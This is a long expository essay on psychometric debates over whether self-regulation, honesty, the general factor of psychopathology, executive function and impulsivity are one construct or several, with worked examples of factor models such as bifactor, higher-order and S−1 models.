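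Their other explanation is that people do different things on tasks and questionnaires. A task records how quickly or accurately someone responds to unusual stimuli in a tightly controlled situation, whereas on a questionnaire people judge their own behavior across many ordinary situations. Tasks also encourage people to do their best, while on questionnaires they report what they usually do. A person might be very good at ignoring distractions for twenty minutes in a laboratory but rarely bother to do so at home.

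For example, Dang and colleagues cite a study of empathy in people with "dark" personality traits, such as narcissism and psychopathy. These traits were strongly related to self-reported empathy but unrelated to scores on reliable behavioral tests of it. This suggests that such people can tell what others feel but are not inclined to empathize. If so, the tests measure an ability and the questionnaires measure a disposition, and it makes sense to give them separate names. The evidence for this split is that a third variable, the dark traits, relates to only one of the two measures. The weak correlation between the measures would not have been enough on its own.

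Dang and colleagues also describe a split that may have been a mistake. The implicit association test infers racial bias from how quickly people sort words and faces into paired categories. Its scores hardly correlate with the racial attitudes people report, which is one reason many psychologists believe implicit bias is distinct from explicit bias. But the test may be poor at detecting differences between people, in which case the weak correlation would not be evidence for a second kind of bias.

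Another possible reason for the gap is timing. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* (2026) found that stop-signal task scores were largely independent of questionnaire scores. It cites a large study by Huang and colleagues, who also found behavioral measures of impulsivity less reliable than self-reports. The 2026 study suggests that one laboratory session captures a person's momentary state, while a questionnaire covers weeks or longer. This may well be true of single tasks, but it cannot fully explain the Stanford results, because scores on the task factors stayed stable for months and the gap remained.

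In 2019 the psychologists Naomi Friedman and Marie Banich replied to the Stanford team's findings on reliability, arguing that questionnaires and tasks assess different aspects of self-regulation and that researchers need both. *The measurement of self-regulation in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study* takes a similar position, noting that tasks depend less on people's self-insight or wish to look good.

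This is sensible advice on what to measure, since each method misses things the other can detect, but it doesn't settle whether self-regulation is one construct. If self-regulation is a common cause of its measures, two aspects of it should have something in common, and a correlation near zero between reliable scores suggests they don't. Self-regulation could still be a composite, like socioeconomic status, made up of an ability and a habit, or it could be a single name for two attributes.

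### Task impurity

Two tasks can also correlate weakly even though they share a method. One reason is task impurity, which means that every task draws on abilities other than the one it is supposed to measure. The Stroop task, for example, also requires people to recognize colors, remember the instructions and respond quickly. Subtracting the response time for words that match their color removes some of these influences, but rarely all of them.

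Suppose that two tasks each load at .4 on inhibition and at .6 on one other ability. Each task then has a reliability of .16 + .36, or .52. If the other abilities are unrelated, such as color naming in one task and the perception of arrows in the other, the tasks correlate at .16, or .31 after correction for noise. They seem to measure mostly different things, though inhibition is the same in both. If the other ability is general speed in both tasks, they correlate at .52, or 1 after correction. The tasks now seem to measure a single ability, but speed accounts for .36 of the .52 correlation.

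The Stanford data probably contain an example of this. Psychologists can divide the time a person takes to make a quick choice into time for weighing the evidence and time for perceiving the signal and moving the hand. Eisenberg and colleagues found that stop-signal scores, the usual measure of inhibition, fell on the same factor as the estimates of time for perception and movement. They write that without those estimates, the stop-signal scores would probably have formed a separate factor, which researchers would have interpreted as inhibition.

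Impurity can also explain why a task and a questionnaire with the same label disagree. In the angling risk task, people play a fishing game in which each further cast risks their winnings. Researchers often use it to measure risk-taking, but its scores were unrelated to self-reported risk-taking and grouped with scores for working memory and decision-making. Eisenberg and colleagues take this as support for the view that such games measure how well players work out the odds. If that is right, there is no need to divide risk-taking into reported and behavioral kinds, because the game was not measuring risk-taking.

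The usual remedy is to give people several tasks that differ in everything except the target ability, and to analyze only what the tasks share. This removes the influence of color naming if only one task requires it, but not the influence of speed if every task is timed.

### The limits of a crossed design

Crossing traits with methods lets researchers check whether two measures of a trait correlate more than their methods alone would explain. This works even when the methods are not fully independent. If the questionnaire and task methods in the patience and persistence example correlated at .5, the correlation between the two measures of patience would rise from .25 to .43, and the correlation between measures that differ in both trait and method would rise from .08 to about .26. The difference between these two correlations would stay at λ²(1 − φ_T), or .175. This is why Campbell and Fiske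 preferred comparing correlations within the matrix to judging the size of a single one.

But the matrix may not show whether the traits or the methods are related. The original example assumed that the traits correlate at .3 and the methods at 0. Suppose instead that the traits are unrelated, the methods correlate at about .17, and the loadings are .42 for traits and .66 for methods. Every correlation and reliability in the matrix would be the same. More participants would not help, because the two explanations predict identical data.

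The psychologist Philip Vernon estimated that a general factor accounted for 61 percent of the systematic variance in a set of tests on mechanical and electrical knowledge, each with verbal and pictorial questions. Campbell and Fiske noted that this factor could reflect real competence, perhaps from experience in industrial workshops, or features shared by all the tests, such as the multiple-choice format and test-taking skill. They thought the factor could not be interpreted without adding more distinct methods and more independent traits. If measures of two traits that should be unrelated still correlate across methods, the methods probably overlap.

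Researchers also have to decide what counts as a trait and what counts as a method. A tendency to agree with any statement is a method effect in an anxiety questionnaire, but it is the trait of interest in a study of acquiescence. Campbell and Fiske illustrated this with a test of social intelligence from the 1930s. Its subtests on memory for faces, sense of humor and recognizing mental states correlated with one another at only .23 to .31. They correlated at least as strongly with subtests of general mental alertness, so there was no sign of a separate social intelligence. When Campbell and Fiske treated memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits, and social and abstract content as the methods, the same correlations gave some support to comprehension and vocabulary as distinct abilities.

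With self-control, the method is partly tied to the meaning of the trait. A test of maximum performance is appropriate if self-control means what people can do when they try, but not if it means what they usually do. Researchers therefore can't fill in the matrix by measuring usual behavior with a task that demands maximum effort. When one column contains only abilities and the other only habits, a weak correlation between the columns may come from the method or the trait, and no statistical analysis of those measures can separate the two.

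The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that, strictly speaking, each way of measuring something defines a separate concept, which should have its own name. If psychologists followed this rule, they would have to split a construct every time someone invented a new test. Campbell and Fiske asked only for some agreement between different methods.

Eisenberg and colleagues call for new measures that correlate with both tasks and questionnaires, since without them nobody can estimate how far apart the underlying constructs are. One option is to record how people behave in ordinary life when nobody has asked them to do their best. Such a record captures usual behavior, as a questionnaire does, but like a task, it doesn't depend on people's opinions of themselves. If it correlated with the questionnaires and not with the tasks, the distinction between ability and habit would explain the weak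 correlation between tasks and questionnaires better than the biases of self-report would.

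## How can a construct be both one thing and several?

Tests of honesty about money and about homework might correlate only modestly, even without noise or differences of method, because a general tendency and narrower ones both affect the scores. Statistical models that describe honesty as one thing, as several, or as both can fit the same data equally well.

### Four models of one set of correlations

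Suppose nine tests measure honesty, with three each about money, schoolwork and friendships. Tests on the same topic correlate at .61, and tests on different topics at .25. All scores are standardized, and e is the part of a score that is unrelated to any other test.

In the one-factor model, every test reflects a single source G:

xᵢ = λᵢG + eᵢ

In the correlated-factors model, each group g has its own factor F, and any two of these factors correlate at some value φ:

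xᵢ = λᵢF_g + eᵢ

The higher-order model keeps this equation and adds a reason for the correlations between the group factors, which is that each depends partly on a general factor:

F_g = γ_gG + u_g

In the bifactor model, each test depends directly on the general factor and also on a specific factor S that only its group shares. All of these factors are uncorrelated:

xᵢ = aᵢG + bᵢS_g + eᵢ

| Model | Correlation within a group | Correlation between groups | Values that give .61 and .25 |
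|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | λᵢλⱼ | λᵢλⱼ | None |
| Correlated factors | λᵢλⱼ | λᵢλⱼφ | λ = .78, φ = .41 |
| Higher-order | λᵢλⱼ | λᵢλⱼγ_gγ_h | λ = .78, γ = .64 |
| Bifactor | aᵢaⱼ + bᵢbⱼ | aᵢaⱼ | a = .5, b = .6 |

The one-factor model makes the strictest prediction, which is that r₁₂r₃₄ must equal r₁₃r₂₄ for any four tests. Both products equal λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄, where each λ is a test's loading on the factor. If tests 1 and 2 are about money and tests 3 and 4 are about schoolwork, the first product is .37 and the second is .06, so the model fails.

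The other three models reproduce the correlations exactly, so testing more children would not show which one is right. With three groups of tests, the higher-order model has three γ values to explain three correlations between factors, so it fits as well as the correlated-factors model unless it needs impossible values. Testing it takes at least four groups. The higher-order model is also a restricted bifactor model, in which the ratio of general to specific loadings must be the same for every test in a group.

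### How much of the total score is general?

Whichever model is right, a researcher may want to add up the nine tests. Omega hierarchical (ω_h) is the share of the total score's variance that comes from the general factor of a bifactor model:

ω_h = (Σaᵢ)² / variance of the total score

The nine general loadings of .5 add up to 4.5, so the general factor contributes 4.5², or 20.25, to the variance of the total score. The specific loadings in each group add up to 1.8, so the three groups contribute 3 × 1.8², or 9.72. The remaining variance of .39 in each of the nine tests adds 9 × .39, or 3.51. The total is 33.48, so omega hierarchical is 20.25 / 33.48, or .605.

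The general factor accounts for about 60 percent of the variance in the total score, although tests from different groups correlate at only .25. This is because the general parts add up across all nine tests, while each specific part adds up across only three. The total correlates at .78 with the general factor, compared with .50 for a single test.

Another statistic, explained common variance, is the general factor's share of what the tests have in common before anyone adds them up:

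ECV = Σaᵢ² / (Σaᵢ² + Σbᵢ²)

Here the explained common variance is 2.25 / 5.49, or .41, so the specific factors together account for more of the common variance than the general factor does. If the researcher added five more groups of the same kind, omega hierarchical would rise to .80, but explained common variance would stay at .41. A high omega hierarchical therefore reflects the length and breadth of a test as much as it reflects the construct.

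Researchers often use cutoffs for these figures. *Italian Adaptation and Psychometric Validation of the Cardiac Distress Inventory* uses an omega hierarchical of at least .80 and an explained common variance of at least .70 as rules of thumb for calling a scale "essentially unidimensional". The honesty tests fall below both cutoffs. The questionnaire for people with and without back pain in *Motor action observation evaluation questionnaire* also falls below both, with values of .548 and .441. That study concluded that the questionnaire had both a general component and meaningful specific ones.

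A total score can still be useful when it misses the cutoffs. Suppose some outcome, such as a teacher's trust in the child, correlates at .50 with general honesty and is unrelated to the specific factors. The nine-test total will correlate with that outcome at .39, and the score from the three money tests at only .29. If the outcome instead depends only on the specific factor for money, the money score will correlate with it at .35 and the nine-test total at .16. A researcher could reasonably keep both scores and use them for different purposes.

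High values can also lead researchers to claim too much. *The Total Score of the Level of Personality Functioning Scale* reports an omega hierarchical of .92 and an explained common variance of .84, and calls these results compatible with the view that personality functioning is a "unitary entity". They are, and they give good reason to use the total score. But a unitary construct needs a common source, and neither statistic can show that one exists.

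### General factors without a common cause

In 2006 the psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues showed how a general factor of intelligence could arise without any general ability. They proposed that abilities strengthen one another as children develop, and called this mutualism. A large vocabulary helps a child reason about written problems, for instance, and good reasoning helps the child work out what new words mean. When growth levels off, the level x of each ability satisfies

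xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ mᵢⱼxⱼ

where Kᵢ is the level that ability i would have reached by itself, and mᵢⱼ is how much each unit of another ability j adds to it.

This mechanism can produce exactly the same correlations as the nine honesty tests. Suppose that each of nine tests measures a different ability without error, that the K values are equally variable and unrelated, and that m is .224 for abilities in the same group and .026 for abilities in different groups. The tests will correlate at .61 within groups and .25 between them. A bifactor analysis will again give an omega hierarchical of .605, but here the general factor only summarizes the abilities' positive effects on one another.

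In 2016, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published a different explanation, process overlap theory. They argue that every test draws on many mental processes and that different tests share some of these, especially executive processes such as keeping a goal in mind. In a simplified version, a verbal test depends equally on processes A and B, a spatial test on B and C, and a numerical test on C and A. If the three processes are unrelated, each pair of tests correlates at .50. A one-factor model fits perfectly, with loadings of .71, though no process contributes to all three tests. In the full theory, a weakness in one executive process can limit performance on a test even when the other processes the test requires are strong. Kovacs and Conway therefore regard the general factor as a result of the overlap, not its cause.

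These examples show that correlations alone can't establish that a general factor has a common cause, though some general factors may have one. The same limit applies to the common factors that researchers report for executive function and impulsivity. In 2017, van Bork and four co-authors, including van der Maas, made this argument about mental illness and warned that the true model might not be a factor model. An experiment could help, because training one ability should improve the others if mutualism is right, but leave them unchanged if a common cause is the only link between them.

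### Why bifactor models fit so well

Researchers often choose among the four models by checking which one fits the observed correlations most closely. This favors the bifactor model because it has more parameters. For nine tests in three groups, it has 18 loadings, while the correlated-factors model has nine loadings and three correlations. The usual fit statistics penalize extra parameters, but real data contain small irregularities, such as two questions with similar wording, and the additional loadings can fit many of them.

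*Model Fit Is a Fallible Indicator of Model Quality* (Greene, Eaton and colleagues, 2022) shows this effect in simulations. Statistics that penalize extra parameters tended to favor the correlated-factors model when the simulated data had no such irregularities. When the data did have them, the bifactor model fit better, even though the correlated-factors model was substantively correct. The bifactor model's advantage grew with sample size.

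A model's fitting propensity is its ability to fit many different patterns of data, and it depends on more than the number of parameters. Bonifay, Cai and colleagues showed this in *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models* by fitting three bifactor models, each with 48 parameters, to 10,000 random sets of correlations among 16 variables. The model with three specific factors met a chosen cutoff for fit in 41.7 percent of the sets, compared with 29.6 percent for the model with five. More pairs of variables share a specific factor when there are three (35 of 120) than when there are five (18), so the model with three can account for more of what the general factor leaves unexplained.

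Researchers still dispute how much of the bifactor model's advantage comes from its form. Bader and Moshagen concluded in 2022, from three million simulated data sets, that the number of parameters explains nearly all of it, so standard statistics allow a fair comparison. Bonifay and colleagues object that this study included only positive correlations and discarded many data sets on which some model failed to reach a solution. The first objection matters little in practice, since tests of abilities and symptoms mostly do correlate positively. The new simulations also don't compare an ordinary bifactor model with a correlated-factors model that has the same number of parameters. Whichever side is right, a bifactor model can come closest to the data by fitting irregularities, without describing how the data arose.

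### The general factor of psychopathology

This problem is central to a dispute in psychiatry. Roughly half of people who meet the criteria for one psychiatric diagnosis also meet the criteria for another (Pettersson, 2025, *On the psychometric properties and genomic etiology of the general factor*). Since about 2012, many researchers have fitted bifactor models to symptoms and diagnoses and found a general factor, which they call p. Some interpret it as a vulnerability that contributes to all mental disorders.

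Watts, Greene and colleagues (2023) object in *A Critical Evaluation of the P-Factor Literature* that p-factor researchers mistake good fit for validity, support weak theories with loosely specified tests, and produce general factors that replicate poorly. They found that the loadings of three scales from a family of questionnaires about young people ranged from .17 to .87 across studies. In an earlier test, Watts and others removed one of 15 measures at a time from the same data. According to Greene and colleagues, the correlations between the resulting general factors ranged from about −.9 to .9.

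Pettersson defends the factor on both points. The eight lowest loadings all came from one Dutch sample, and six of them came from teachers' ratings of six-year-olds. He also repeated the removal test in ten other data sets. The average correlation between the loadings before and after a removal was .77 in a sample of psychiatric outpatients and .91 or more in each of the other nine data sets. So the extreme instability that Watts and others found does not seem typical.

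He also reversed the order of the loadings in eight samples, so that the symptoms or diagnoses with the highest loadings now had the lowest. People's scores on the original and reversed factors still correlated at .87 on average. This is good evidence that a total score for psychiatric problems is robust, but little evidence of a common cause. When all symptoms correlate positively, most sets of positive weights will rank people in much the same order, and this would also happen if the symptoms caused one another.

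The total appears useful. In Swedish studies by Pettersson and others, the general factor predicted later suicidal thoughts, criminal convictions and overdoses, even though the data on symptoms came from different sources than the data on outcomes.

Pettersson concedes that a general factor can appear without a common cause, but argues that mutual causation fits the evidence badly. If emotional and behavioral problems kept worsening each other, the general factor should become stronger as children grow up. A meta-analysis of 65 studies found that its strength stayed constant from childhood to adolescence. This counts against mutual causation whose effect keeps building over those years, but the effect could have leveled off in early childhood. The finding also has no bearing on whether overlapping processes produce the general factor.

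Genetic studies have not resolved the question either. If a genetic variant acts only on a common cause, its effect on each disorder should follow that disorder's loading on the general factor. Grotzinger and colleagues looked for such variants in data on eleven disorders. They found 66 with a bifactor model and only two with a higher-order model, and saw little use for a single dimension of genetic risk. Pettersson then simulated variants that affected both the general factor and at least one specific factor. The method missed the effect on the general factor about 98 percent of the time, so finding few such variants is weak evidence against a general factor. Pettersson claims only that a genetic basis for the general factor is possible.

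### When the general factor is really a specific one

Even a general factor that replicates may not be general. With three groups, the higher-order model implies that the share of the first group factor's variance that comes from the general factor is

γ₁² = φ₁₂φ₁₃ / φ₂₃

For the honesty tests, this share is .41 in every group. Heinrich, Geiser and colleagues (2021), in *On the Meaning of the “P Factor” in Symmetrical Bifactor Models*, asked 450 people nine questions, three each about sadness, low appetite and trouble concentrating. Sadness correlated at .74 with trouble concentrating and .52 with low appetite, and trouble concentrating correlated at .40 with low appetite. The formula gives a share of .74 × .52 / .40, or .96, for sadness, which leaves almost nothing specific to it.

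The bifactor model fit better than the correlated-factors model, but its supposed general factor of depression was again in effect a sadness factor. The sadness questions loaded between .86 and .96 on it, and none of their specific loadings differed significantly from zero.

The formula can even give impossible results. In one study that Heinrich and colleagues discuss, the factor for thought disorders correlated at .85 with emotional problems and .58 with behavioral problems, while emotional and behavioral problems correlated at .33 with each other. The general factor would have to explain 149 percent of the variance in thought disorders. The estimated variance of the specific factor can then be negative, and researchers often respond by deleting that factor. Caspi and colleagues did this in their influential 2014 study of p. Scores on their general factor correlated at .997 with scores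 on the thought-disorder factor from the correlated-factors model, so the two were practically the same variable.

Caspi and colleagues later complained, in *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)*, that researchers had confused the idea of p with the bifactor model. It is fair to separate the two, since a general vulnerability could exist even if the bifactor model measures it badly. But then the model's good fit can't be evidence for the vulnerability.

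Heinrich and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what the general factor should mean. In their preferred model, the bifactor S−1, the researcher picks one group of tests as the reference and gives it no specific factor:

xᵢ = aᵢG + eᵢ for tests in the reference group

xᵢ = aᵢG + bᵢS_g + eᵢ for all other tests

G is now the factor behind the reference group, and each S is the part of another group that G does not predict. The S factors may correlate with each other. Heinrich and colleagues used sadness as the reference group. When they replaced the questions on appetite and concentration with questions on early waking and indecision, the loadings of the sadness questions changed by no more than .01.

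A factor can explain most of the variance in a total score without being general. When the money tests are the reference for the nine honesty tests, they load at .78 on G, the other tests load at .32, and the two remaining specific factors correlate at .29. These values also reproduce every correlation exactly. G is now only honesty about money, but it still accounts for 54 percent of the variance in the total score, compared with 60 percent for the general factor.

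The S−1 model makes the factors easier to interpret, but it only shows how well one chosen attribute, the reference, predicts the others. Fit can't identify the right reference, since a model using schoolwork or friendships would fit the honesty data just as well as one using money. Heinrich and colleagues say the choice has to come from theory.

They consider the ordinary bifactor model suitable when the groups are interchangeable. For example, if several randomly chosen friends of a person answer the same questions about that person, the general factor is the friends' average opinion, and other friends would have served equally well. But money, schoolwork and friendships are not a random sample of the situations in which a child might lie, so a researcher who replaced friendships with sports might find a different general factor.

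## Is executive function one ability or several?

Psychologists have applied all of these models to executive function, the control people exert over their thoughts and actions to reach a goal. According to *Miyake Revisited*, early theorists proposed a single "central executive" that coordinated all lower-level mental processes.

By the 1990s, researchers had tested many groups on complex tasks such as the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must work out a sorting rule and notice when it changes. Scores on different tasks usually correlated at .40 or less, and researchers often took this as a reason to split executive function. Miyake, Friedman and colleagues (2000), in *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, objected that this didn't follow, because the tasks were unreliable and task impurity could hide a shared ability. So they ran a study with simpler tasks, and it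 still shapes most research on the subject.

### Three abilities and nine tasks

Miyake and colleagues chose three abilities that seemed basic enough to define precisely. They defined inhibition as deliberately overriding a dominant response. In the antisaccade task, a black square flashes on one side of a screen, and then an arrow appears on the other side for 150 milliseconds. People have to report the arrow's direction, which is hard if they have reflexively looked at the square.

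Shifting is moving back and forth between tasks. In the number–letter task, a pair such as 7G appears in one of four quadrants of the screen. In the top half, people judge whether the number is odd or even, and in the bottom half, whether the letter is a consonant or a vowel. The score is the extra time they take when they have to switch, which averaged about half a second.

Updating is replacing old information in memory with new information. In the letter memory task, letters appear one at a time, and people have to recall the last four. They don't know when the list will end, so they have to keep adding the newest letter and dropping the oldest.

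The sample was 137 students at the University of Colorado, who did three tasks for each ability in two sessions.

| Ability | Task | What people do | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting | Plus–minus | Alternate between adding 3 and subtracting 3 | Unknown |
| Shifting | Number–letter | Judge the number or the letter, depending on position | .91 |
| Shifting | Local–global | Count the lines of a large figure or of the small figures that form it | .59 |
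| Updating | Keep track | Remember the latest word in each of several categories | .31 |
| Updating | Tone monitoring | Respond to every fourth tone of each pitch | .63 |
| Updating | Letter memory | Recall the last four letters | .42 |
| Inhibition | Antisaccade | Avoid looking at a flashing square | .77 |
| Inhibition | Stop-signal | Sort words, but hold back at a tone | .92 |
| Inhibition | Stroop | Name the color of a mismatched color word | .72 |

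*The Nature and Organization of Individual Differences in Executive Functions* (Miyake and Friedman, 2012) explains that the tasks for each ability should look different from one another on the surface to limit task impurity.

No two of the nine tasks correlated above .34. But tasks for the same ability correlated more strongly than tasks for different abilities, as the averages show:

| | Shifting tasks | Updating tasks | Inhibition tasks |
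|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting tasks | .29 | | |
| Updating tasks | .16 | .25 | |
| Inhibition tasks | .09 | .14 | .19 |

A correlated-factors model estimates how strongly the abilities themselves correlate. If the tasks in each set depend equally on their ability, the estimate is roughly

φ = r_between / √(r_within,1 × r_within,2)

where r_between is the average correlation between tasks from different sets, and each r_within is the average within one set. For updating and inhibition, this gives .14 / √(.25 × .19), or about .64. The model's own estimate was .63, with .56 for shifting and updating and .42 for shifting and inhibition. The formula resembles Spearman's correction, but correlations within a set take the place of reliabilities. It therefore removes whatever is peculiar to a single task, such as skill at naming colors, as well as random error.

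Miyake and colleagues then tested whether simpler models would fit as well. Misfit, measured by χ², was 20.29 when they treated the three abilities as separate but correlated, 36.17 when they treated them as one, and 47.03 when they treated them as unrelated. An increase of 7.81 would have been enough to reject either simpler model. They concluded that the abilities are distinct but have something in common, a pattern they called "unity and diversity".

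The three abilities also predicted performance on different complex tasks. People who were good at shifting were less likely to keep using an old rule in the card-sorting test. People who were good at inhibition needed fewer moves to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that often requires moving a disk away from its goal. Updating was the main predictor of how many words people could remember while checking sums.

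Shifting and updating might have seemed distinct only because of how the tasks were scored, since all the shifting scores were response times and all the updating scores measured accuracy. The card-sorting result is evidence against this explanation, because shifting predicted errors even though it was measured by response times. The result for remembering words doesn't help rule it out, because that score measured accuracy, as the updating scores did.

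### How strong was the evidence for three abilities?

The evidence for separating updating from inhibition was thin. Treating them as one ability raised χ² by 4.00, just above the 3.84 needed to reject that model. The 95% confidence interval for their correlation ran from .30 to .96, and narrowing it to ±.10 with the same tasks would take about 1,500 people. Even the one-factor model would have passed the usual χ² test of fit. Miyake and colleagues could reject it only because they compared it with a better-fitting model.

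Inhibition was also the least coherent of the three abilities. The tasks measuring it were fairly reliable, but they correlated at only .18 to .20, or .22 to .27 after correction for noise. By contrast, the keep-track and letter-memory tasks correlated at .34 despite low reliabilities, or .94 after correction. The inhibition results may have been fragile, since Miyake and colleagues excluded two people whose scores greatly affected the correlations among those tasks.

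### A common factor that absorbs inhibition

Friedman, Miyake and others later revised the model, and Friedman and Miyake reviewed the evidence for the new version in 2017. According to *Bilingual advantages in executive functioning*, all nine tasks in the revised model depend on a common factor. The updating tasks also share a factor of their own, as do the shifting tasks, but the inhibition tasks do not. The revised model is therefore a bifactor model with inhibition as the reference group.

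Miyake and Friedman interpret the common factor as the "ability to maintain task goals and goal-related information" (quoted in Löffler, Frischkorn and colleagues, 2024, *The common factor of executive functions*). In the Stroop task, for example, people have to remember to name the color a word is printed in, and someone who loses track of that goal will tend to read the word instead. If this interpretation is right, doing well on inhibition tasks may not require a separate ability to suppress responses.

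Inhibition could instead be what the three abilities have in common, as Miyake and colleagues suggested in 2000, because updating requires people to discard old information and shifting requires them to abandon the previous task. The common factor in the revised model is whatever the inhibition tasks share, and the model would fit equally well whether researchers called that goal maintenance or inhibition.

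In the original data, updating appears closer to the common factor than inhibition does. Based on the three correlations from 2000, a higher-order general factor would explain 84 percent of the variance in updating but 47 percent (.63 × .42 / .56) of the variance in inhibition. These estimates come from 137 people and are too uncertain to count against the revised model, but the case for absorbing inhibition into the common factor has to come from later data.

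### Would the same model win again?

*The unity and diversity of executive functions* (2018), a review by Karr and colleagues, collected factor analyses of executive function in 46 samples totaling 9,756 people. The studies usually reported a model that fit well, but not always the same one. To test how dependable these results were, the reviewers took the published correlations from 21 samples, simulated 5,000 new samples from each, and fitted seven models to every simulated sample.

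In many cases the software could not find a proper solution. The table shows how often it found one for four of the models in the ten adult samples, and how often the model also fit acceptably by two common statistics, CFI and RMSEA. RMSEA penalizes complex models more heavily than CFI does.

| Model | Proper solution | Also acceptable by CFI | Also acceptable by RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | 95% | 8% | 13% |
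| Updating and inhibition merged | 71% | 19% | 36% |
| Three correlated factors | 45% | 25% | 32% |
| Common factor plus updating and shifting | 57% | 41% | 42% |

A full bifactor model, which also has a specific factor for inhibition, fit best when the software could estimate it, but the software could do so in only 24 percent of the adult simulations. Friedman and Miyake's revised model did better overall, though it still failed more than half the time.

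Karr and colleagues counted how often each model fit clearly better than the others, and in adults the result also depended on the fit statistic. The revised model fit best most often by CFI, in 26 to 30 percent of simulated samples depending on the cutoff, while the one-factor model did so by RMSEA, in 26 to 32 percent. In children and adolescents, the one-factor model fit best most often by both statistics.

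Karr and colleagues also checked the models that the original researchers had endorsed. In the adult studies, these models fit acceptably in only 37 percent of the simulated samples by CFI and 44 percent by RMSEA. The reviewers suspect that the literature is biased toward models that happened to fit well in a small sample and might not fit well in another.

These rates are probably too pessimistic. Published correlations already contain sampling error, and simulating new samples from them adds more, so even a correct model would seem to fit worse than it would in a new group of people. But the disagreement between the fit statistics is a problem even without this extra error. If the choice of model depends on how heavily a statistic penalizes complexity, the data provide little evidence about the number of abilities.

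### Do inhibition tasks measure one thing?

In the adult samples that Karr and colleagues reanalyzed, the average correlation was .16 between inhibition tasks, compared with .30 between shifting tasks and .38 between updating tasks. In the revised model, inhibition tasks correlate only through the common factor. A correlation of .16 implies loadings of about .40, so the common factor would explain only about 16 percent of the variance in a typical inhibition task.

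In *Should we stop thinking about inhibition* (2018), Rey-Mermet, Gade and Oberauer gave younger and older adults eleven inhibition tasks, including two versions each of the Stroop and flanker tasks. The scores were reliable, but the tasks correlated only weakly. The best model had two factors, one for overriding dominant responses and one for ignoring distractions. Older adults did worse than younger ones on the first and better on the second.

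The two factors explained little of the variation in the tasks, so that difference with age is a weaker reason than usual to split inhibition in two. Rey-Mermet and colleagues questioned whether inhibition is at all useful as a construct for describing differences between people.

A defender of the 2000 study could attribute some of the weak correlations to the range of the eleven tasks. Miyake and colleagues had limited inhibition to the deliberate suppression of dominant responses, and ignoring the arrows in a flanker task is arguably something else. But that difference does not explain why tasks of the same kind also had so little in common. Löffler and colleagues report that another team, led by Stefan Krumm, used tasks from the 2000 study and still found no inhibition factor.

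Unreliability explains weak correlations better in some studies than in others. A review by Claudia von Bastian and others, which Löffler and colleagues summarize, found an average reliability of .63 for inhibition scores and .78 for shifting and updating scores. If both tasks have a reliability of .63, an observed correlation of .16 corrects to only .25. For a true correlation of .80 to appear as .16, both tasks would need a reliability of .20. Some inhibition scores are that unreliable, but those of Rey-Mermet and colleagues were not.

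The problem with inhibition tasks also affects the common factor. *How can we achieve a good measurement of attentional control* defines attentional control as the ability to maintain a goal in the face of distraction, which is nearly how Miyake and Friedman describe the common factor. The paper notes that researchers have struggled to establish attentional control as a construct. If inhibition tasks are the purest measures of goal maintenance, as the revised model implies, they should correlate with one another much more strongly than they do.

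### Is the common factor just speed?

Löffler and colleagues propose that the tasks correlate because some people process information faster than others. They tested 148 people aged 18 to 60 on nine executive tasks and three simpler ones. In one of the simpler tasks, people only had to report which side of the screen a plus sign appeared on.

Löffler and colleagues took their scores from the diffusion model, a mathematical description of how people make quick choices. In it, a person gathers evidence until it reaches the threshold for one of two answers. The drift rate is how fast the evidence builds up. Researchers estimate it from response times and errors together, which avoids the usual practice of scoring some abilities by time and others by accuracy. For each executive task, Löffler and colleagues used the drift rate from the more demanding condition, without subtracting the easier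 condition's rate. They used the three simpler tasks to separate general speed from executive control.

One study found a single common factor behind the executive tasks, and speed on the simpler tasks accounted for all of it. It also cites an earlier study by Gidon Frischkorn and others, in which the added executive demands of the tasks explained very little of the differences in people's performance. If speed is the whole explanation, people who do well on executive tasks take in information faster but are not better at controlling their thoughts.

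This seriously challenges the idea that the common factor reflects goal maintenance, but the study's sample was hardly larger than the one in 2000, so it could easily have missed small factors specific to updating or shifting. Participants also ranged in age from 18 to 60, and because people tend to slow down with age, that range would strengthen the correlations among all timed tasks.

The scoring may also have favored the speed account. The updating tasks used in 2000 measured how much people recalled, without requiring a fast response. Löffler and colleagues turned updating into a series of quick choices, so that all nine tasks shared a method with the speed tasks. This made the scores comparable but may have created some of the overlap.

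The simpler tasks also required some executive function. One required people to hold five digits in memory and decide whether a new digit was among them. Even the easiest task requires people to remember the instructions and pay attention. The overlap could therefore mean that goal maintenance helps people respond quickly, rather than that speed makes them look good at goal maintenance. Correlations from a single study can't distinguish these explanations.

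Researchers still use the older framework. *Genetic and Environmental Associations Between Processing Speed and Executive Functions*, published in 2026, distinguishes inhibition, updating and shifting, and examines how they relate to processing speed from adolescence to adulthood.

### How the comparison shapes the verdict

Each of these conclusions depended on which alternatives the researchers considered. In 2000, Miyake and colleagues found that three correlated factors fit the data better than one factor or three unrelated ones, but they did not test the model with a common factor that Friedman and Miyake later preferred. Karr and colleagues found two adult studies that reported two factors without testing a three-factor model. Without simple speed tasks, researchers cannot tell whether a common factor is anything more than speed.

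*The Psychometric Structure of Executive Functions* examined the three-factor model using meta-analysis and network modeling. Network modeling can link measures directly to one another, as mutualism does, without assuming a common source.

Unreliable tasks may fail to form a factor even when the ability they are meant to measure exists. Updating and shifting are better supported as separate abilities than inhibition is, because the tasks for each correlate more strongly with one another and still form their own factor in the revised model. Inhibition tasks correlate poorly even when they are reliable. There is good evidence that executive tasks have something in common, but not that what they share is a form of control.

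Even two studies that use the same task may not measure the same thing. Karr and colleagues counted six ways of scoring the Stroop task in 16 studies of adults. Some studies used difference scores, while others used only the response time for difficult trials, which also reflects general speed. Both kinds of score went into the analyses as measures of inhibition.

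## Should impulsivity be abandoned as a single construct?

Psychologists use "impulsivity" for at least four kinds of behavior: acting rashly when upset or excited, acting without planning, failing to hold back a response, and preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. Questionnaires usually measure rashness and planning, while go/no-go and stop-signal tasks measure how well people hold back a response. To measure the preference for immediate rewards, researchers might offer 50 yuan in a month or a smaller sum today, and vary the smaller sum until the person finds the two equally attractive. The more someone gives up to avoid the wait, the steeper their delay discounting.

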